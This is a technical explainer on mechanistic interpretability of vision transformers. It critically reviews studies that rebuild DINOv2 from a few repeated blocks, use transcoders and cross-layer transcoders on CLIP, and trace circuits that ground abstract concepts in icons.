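Uniform similarity between layers could come from repeated refinement, since layers that only improve an estimate should resemble one another, or from skip connections. Suppose a layer adds a vector perpendicular to a token and a third as long. The cosine similarity between the token before and after is then 1/√(1 + 1/9) ≈ 0.95, even though the layer has added something entirely new. A ResNet also has skip connections, but it changes the dimensions of its activations between stages, so no vector can pass unchanged through the whole network. In a ViT, a new "round fruit" or "Granny Smith" feature could be a small addition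 to a token that otherwise stays much the same.

### Rebuilding a ViT from a few repeated blocks

Jacobs and colleagues addressed this problem by swapping layers to test what layers do as well as how similar their outputs are. They also asked how few distinct layers a ViT needs. They trained copies of DINOv2, called Raptors, in which a single block replaces each group of similar neighbouring layers and runs once for every layer in the group. A copy has to reproduce the activations at every layer, because a network could reach the right final answer in a completely different way.

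For the 12-layer Base model with two blocks, one block runs seven times and the other five. With three blocks, they run seven, three and two times. With four, they run four, three, three and two times.

Jacobs and colleagues first gave each block the correct activations from DINOv2 and trained it to predict the next layer's. A three-block copy trained only this way reached 3.9% accuracy on ImageNet, because small errors accumulate when a block works from its own outputs. The researchers therefore moved gradually to training on the copy's own predictions, then joined the blocks and trained them together.

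They tested the copies by training linear models on the final representations for three tasks. Higher segmentation scores and lower distance errors are better.

| Model | Distinct blocks | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor | 2 | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor | 3 | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor | 4 | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2, Small | 12 | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |
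| DINOv2, Base (the original) | 12 | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |

A copy with two blocks keeps about 96% of the original's ImageNet accuracy, and one with three keeps about 98%. The copies do less well on segmentation and distance estimation, which need detailed information about each patch. Even a copy with four blocks does worse on these tasks than the smaller DINOv2 model. The parts of an object also have to be combined in the patch tokens, so a copy could classify well and still have lost something that matters for the hypothesis.

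The copy's activations also match the original's less closely than one would expect from the accuracies. Jacobs and colleagues report a cosine similarity mostly above 0.7, but at 0.7 only about half of a vector's squared length lies along the original direction (0.7² = 0.49). A copy could therefore lose rare or weak features, and they do not check whether individual features survive.

A block also behaves slightly differently each time it runs. It receives a signal indicating which layer it is imitating and rescales its attention output, MLP output and final output accordingly. Adding this signal raised the accuracy of a three-block copy from 72.7% to 75.2% at an intermediate stage of development, so most of the copy's performance did not come from the signal.

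A more serious difficulty is that Raptors could reproduce the activations of small *untrained* ViTs even better than those of trained ones. An untrained network has learned neither refinement nor a hierarchy, so successfully copying a ViT with a few blocks doesn't show that training produced a reusable procedure. The architecture seems to account for part of the effect. Skip connections don't fully explain it, since removing them from an untrained ViT made the copy only slightly worse. Training also matters, because when Jacobs and colleagues randomly dropped layers while training small ViTs, higher dropping rates made the layers more similar and the copies more accurate.

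### What repetition rules out

A reused layer can still build a hierarchy if its input changes from one pass to the next. For example, if a block joins adjoining pieces of contour into pieces twice as long, a contour that starts as pieces one patch long can span the 14-patch grid of ViT-B/16 after four passes. Each level depends on the one before, although no part of the network is dedicated to a particular level.

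The Raptors therefore count against the idea that each level needs its own kind of layer, but they provide little evidence about whether the levels exist. In the layer swaps, moving a layer to another group made the model collapse, which suggests that DINOv2 changes what it does at a few points. In the two- and three-block versions, the first of these boundaries comes after layer 7, counting from 1. Jacobs and colleagues did not label the features on either side, so the change there might be from object parts to whole objects, or it might have no simple description.

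Their analysis of how tokens move through the network also supports refinement. They measured the angle between each token's vector at every layer and its final vector in DINOv2-Giant. Tokens gradually turned towards their final directions, which were similar for images of the same class. When they added a small random disturbance to a token, its path bent back towards the original path. This resembles the prediction that later layers repair early damage.

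Part of that repair may come from the vectors growing longer with depth, which reduces the angle by which an uncorrected disturbance turns them. A disturbance of length 1 tilts a perpendicular vector of length 10 by about 5.7 degrees, but one of length 30 by only about 1.9 degrees. A random disturbance also differs from the removal of "green", because later layers might ignore a random direction but depend heavily on a colour feature.

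The class token behaves differently from the patch tokens. It changes direction sharply near the end of the network, and its speed changes at the boundaries between groups of layers, which fits poorly with a constant rate of accumulation. Jacobs and colleagues attribute this behavior to the class token gathering information from the whole image, which could happen late even if the patch tokens had built up their contents gradually.

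### Replacing MLPs with sparse features

Comparisons of whole layers can't show which features depend on which. Transcoders can help, because they predict an MLP's output from the vector x that enters it:

z = TopK(Ex + b)

ŷ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

The rows of E score the features, as the rows of W do in an SAE. Each active feature i adds its own direction dᵢ. The vectors b and c are learned offsets.

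This makes direct links between layers easy to calculate. If feature s lies in an earlier layer than feature t, the amount s adds to the score of t is

zₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

where eₜ is the row of E that belongs to t. Suppose "red" has an activation of 2, and the direction it writes has an overlap of 0.4 with the direction that "fire" reads. Red then adds 0.8 to the score of fire. The overlap is the same for every image, and only the activation changes. The formula treats layer normalisation as a fixed rescaling and covers only the direct route through the residual stream, so routes through attention need additional terms.

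Chatzoudis and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for CLIP. Unlike a feature in a standard transcoder, a feature in these can also write directly to the MLP outputs of later layers. They tested the transcoders by replacing the real MLP outputs with the predicted ones. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the original ViT-B/32 had an accuracy of 80.4%. Accuracy was 80.9% when they replaced the outputs of all 12 MLPs for the class token, but fell to 68.9% when they did so for every token.

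The accuracy loss comes from the earlier layers. Counting from 0, replacing layers 7 to 11 for every token gave 80.4% accuracy, and replacing layers 3 to 11 gave 75.4%. The imitation is therefore least reliable when it includes the early layers, where patch tokens begin to form and simple concepts should appear. Standard transcoders reached 70.1% with all layers replaced, about the same as cross-layer ones, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer a description with links across several layers.

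To measure how much layer i contributes to the output ŷ of layer j, Chatzoudis and colleagues calculate

C = (c · ŷ) / ‖ŷ‖²

where c is the part of ŷ that comes from the features of layer i. They average this over tokens and images. If one layer contributes (3, 0) and another contributes (0, 4), the output is (3, 4), and their scores are 9/25 = 0.36 and 16/25 = 0.64. A negative score means that a layer works against the combined output.

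As described earlier, most of the credit for patch tokens went to the layer that produced the output, while credit for the class token was spread across many layers. Several early layers contributed at least as much to the class token as the final layer. Even for patch tokens, the first layer received a noticeable share of the credit at every depth. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that edges and textures may persist instead of disappearing into more complex features, much like the simple features that bypass later processing in CNNs.

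Early class-token features could score highly without carrying any information about the image. The formula for the cross-layer transcoder has no offset, so the features also have to supply whatever part of the output is the same for every image. Early class-token features could easily supply that part, because the class token starts out identical for all images and, in the supervised ViT that Raghu and colleagues examined, changed little in the first half of the network.

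The researchers also tested the scores by ablation. For each image, they removed the highest-scoring layer from the reconstruction of the last MLP's output, or kept only the four highest-scoring layers. The accuracies below are for ViT-B/32, with the change applied to all tokens.

| Dataset | All layers kept | Highest-scoring layer removed | Only the top four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.3% | 59.7% | 60.0% |
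| COCO | 43.3% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.5% | 74.9% | 80.6% |

On ImageNet-100, four layers were enough and the top layer clearly mattered. The results were weaker on the other datasets. On CIFAR-100, keeping only four layers reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the top layer, and on COCO neither change made much difference. The test measures only what the last MLP adds. The class token that reaches the classifier also contains what attention and earlier MLPs added, so the scores break down only part of the final representation.

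### A shortcut that hides the middle step

The ability to write to later layers creates another problem. A cross-layer transcoder can make a computation with several steps look like a sum of single steps. In 2026, researchers demonstrated this with a small network whose weights they had set by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

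where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first MLP checks each pair:

e = max(0, a − b − 1), f = max(0, b − a − 1)

g = max(0, c − d − 1), h = max(0, d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f equals 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same holds for c and d with g and h. The second MLP combines the results:

i = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, then e and h are 1, f and g are 0, and i is 1. If c and d were equal, only e would be active, and i would be 0. This is a build-up because the answer depends on intermediate results that the network has to compute first.

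A single step can give the same answers. The expression is true for only four of the 16 possible inputs, so one feature can recognise each of those four directly. For the input above, that feature is

p = max(0, a − b − c + d − 3)

which equals 1 for this input and 0 for the other 15. A cross-layer transcoder can put p in the first layer and let it write to both MLP outputs, so that it sets e, h and i all at once. With enough pressure to use few features, the trained transcoder learned a lookup table of this kind. It reproduced both MLPs perfectly without activating a single feature in the second layer. A standard transcoder, whose features cannot write ahead, learned second-layer features that read e, f, g and h, as the real network does.

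Training favours the shortcut because it needs fewer active features. For the example input, the faithful description uses three features, for e, h and i, while the shortcut uses only p. Some training methods also penalise how strongly a feature writes to other layers, but they base the penalty on the combined length of everything the feature writes. A feature that writes with strength 1 to four layers therefore has a penalty of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features that each write with strength 1 to one layer have a total penalty of 4.

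Ablation distinguishes the real network from the shortcut. If e, f, g and h are all set to 0 before the second MLP, the real network always outputs i = 0, while the shortcut still produces i from the first layer. The two can also disagree on inputs outside the original 16. For example, with a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the network computes e = 2 and i = 1, but all four lookup features are 0.

There are signs of the same bias in language models. In GPT-2 Small, cross-layer transcoders often activated more than three times as many features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas standard transcoders used similar numbers throughout. This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the correct circuit in GPT-2 and the early layers might really do more of the computation.

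A direct link in a ViT's cross-layer circuit is therefore ambiguous. A link from "green" in layer 1 to "Granny Smith" in layer 10 might mean that an MLP in layer 10 reads the colour straight from the residual stream, or that the transcoder has skipped intermediate steps through "green fruit" and "apple". This makes the credit spread across many layers for CLIP's class token weak evidence for accumulation. The result for patch tokens is more reliable, because the bias would shift credit to early layers, yet most of the credit stayed with the layer that produced the output.

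Circuits that link only neighbouring layers have the opposite weakness, so counting the steps in either kind of diagram does not show how many steps the network takes.

### Icons of abstract concepts

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, used a method between these extremes. They trained a separate transcoder for each layer, so each feature could write only to its own layer, but they allowed links from any layer to any later one. They asked how a ViT recognises an abstract concept such as "angry", which has no appearance of its own, and proposed that it relies on concrete cues, such as fire and an upset face. The title refers to metonymy, in which one thing stands for another closely related to it.

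This relation differs from the one in the hypothesis, because fire is not part of anger in the way that green skin and a round outline are part of a Granny Smith's appearance. Objects are also intermediate concepts here, whereas the apple example ends with a specific object. The step from colours and shapes to objects is therefore the part of the study most relevant to entities. Icons are also much simpler than photographs, with flat colours and little background.

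Ding and colleagues collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 words that people had rated as abstract but fairly easy to picture. GPT-5-nano listed what was visible in the icons and sorted these items into perceptual content (such as colours and shapes), objects, text and abstract meanings. To label a transcoder feature, the researchers measured how its activity correlated with each item over many icons, then kept only the items present in the icon under study. Human annotators agreed with the assigned category in 84.6% of cases where they reached a majority. This supports the sorting, but a feature that detects something GPT-5-nano never listed can still get a plausible label.

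The main analysis traced 3,000 icons through a 12-layer CLIP ViT-B/32. Starting from the score for the correct word, the researchers followed positive links backwards and divided the credit among the features at each step. They call the result MassFlow (MF):

MF(s) = sum over t of [A(s→t) / total positive input to t] × MF(t)

A(s→t) is the strength of the link from feature s to feature t, and the score has an MF of 1. In an invented example, "fire" contributes 3 to the score for "angry" and "face" contributes 1, so their MFs are 0.75 and 0.25. If "fire" gets 2 from "red" and 1 from "jagged", their MFs are 0.5 and 0.25. If "face" gets all its input from "round", the MF of "round" is 0.25. The MFs add up to 1 across the two objects and to 1 again across the three simpler features, so totals over the whole circuit count the same credit more than once.

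In CLIP, MassFlow peaked at layers 0–1 and 4–5, counting from 0, and fell sharply after layer 6. Ding and colleagues conclude that the important routes form early. The formula may produce some of this pattern, because a feature can receive credit only from the layers after it, and late features have few of these. The peak at layers 4–5 is harder to explain this way, since layers 2 and 3 have more layers after them but had lower MassFlow.

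Perceptual features had the largest share of the flow at every depth, while the shares of objects, text and abstract meanings rose gradually. DINOv2 showed similar trends. These results count against a strict sequence in which objects replace colours and shapes at some layer. However, the large share of perceptual features may be partly due to the icons, in which a colour or outline can convey much of the meaning.

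### Paths through the circuit

Ding and colleagues also examined individual paths from the input to the score. After discarding weaker paths, they had 199,140 from 2,308 of the icons, with an average length of 3.86 in a 12-layer network. A typical path therefore skips most of the layers, which is evidence against each layer being a separate level. A sequence of three or four levels would still count as stepwise build-up if each level depended on the one before.

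Some paths had such a sequence. In icons that contained the written word, many paths went from perceptual features to text. One ran from black strokes through "cartoon" and "font" to "bang". DINOv2, which doesn't learn from captions, relied much less on this route. Other paths in CLIP consisted mostly of perceptual features or mostly of objects. These different routes to the same kind of answer suggest that several processes run in parallel.

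The researchers then tested whether the labels along a path came steadily closer in meaning to the target word. They used BERT, a language model, to measure how similar each feature's labels were to the target. Similarity rose gradually along some paths, but along others it stayed flat, peaked early, or fell before rising again.

These shapes are weaker evidence against steps than they appear. If a path's four features were in random order, it would rise at every point only one time in 24, so small errors in the labels can easily break the pattern. Ding and colleagues also rescaled every path to the same spread, which makes minor changes look as large as major ones. Similarity in meaning also isn't the same as progress in a computation, since "fire" might be essential for recognising anger in an icon even if BERT places it further from "angry" than a label earlier in the path.

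To check that the concrete cues were related to their targets, three people judged 300 links with high MassFlow. Among the links with a majority verdict, 74.6% had a specific relation to the target, compared with 22.9% when the researchers paired cues with the wrong targets. MassFlow correlated only weakly with how strongly cues and targets are associated in captions (about 0.07 on average), so the cues were not simply the words that most often accompany the target. The circuits therefore seem to contain meaningful cues, but this doesn't establish that the network uses them.

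### Adding noise to the circuit

Ding and colleagues added random noise to the features on the paths with the highest flow and measured how much the probability of the correct word fell. They repeated the test with four noise strengths and different shares of the circuit. At the second-highest strength, disturbing features that carried half of the MassFlow reduced the probability by a factor of more than seven.

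As a control, they added the same noise to an equal number of randomly chosen features outside the circuit. At the highest noise strength, disturbing the circuit raised the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability) by 1.45 to 3.40, while disturbing the control features raised it by at most 0.006. So the number of disturbed features does not explain the rise in loss.

However, the control doesn't match the random features to the circuit's features by activity. About 95% of the transcoder features are inactive on any one icon, so most of the random ones probably were too. If the noise scales with a feature's contribution, disturbing an inactive feature would do almost nothing. Comparing the circuit with equally active features outside it would give better evidence that the circuit is special.

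In another experiment, the researchers instead disrupted everything except the circuit, then restored other features in order of activation. The circuit alone recovered almost none of the correct word's score. With 3% of the outside features restored, the score reached 50% of its original value, and with 4% it reached 98%. When they kept a random set of features in place of the circuit, the score stayed low however many of the others they restored. The circuit was therefore necessary in this test but far from sufficient.

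The 4% figure for the additional features, which Ding and colleagues call a small complement, is misleading if it refers to all features outside the circuit. The 12 transcoders have 589,824 features in total, so 4% is about 23,600, while an average circuit contains 162. Since 95% of features are inactive, 4% would include most of the active ones. The prediction seems to depend on a lot of activity outside the traced paths.

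Neither experiment tests the order of the steps. The researchers changed features in many layers at once and measured only the model's final answer, so they did not test whether disturbing the "red" feature weakens the "fire" feature.
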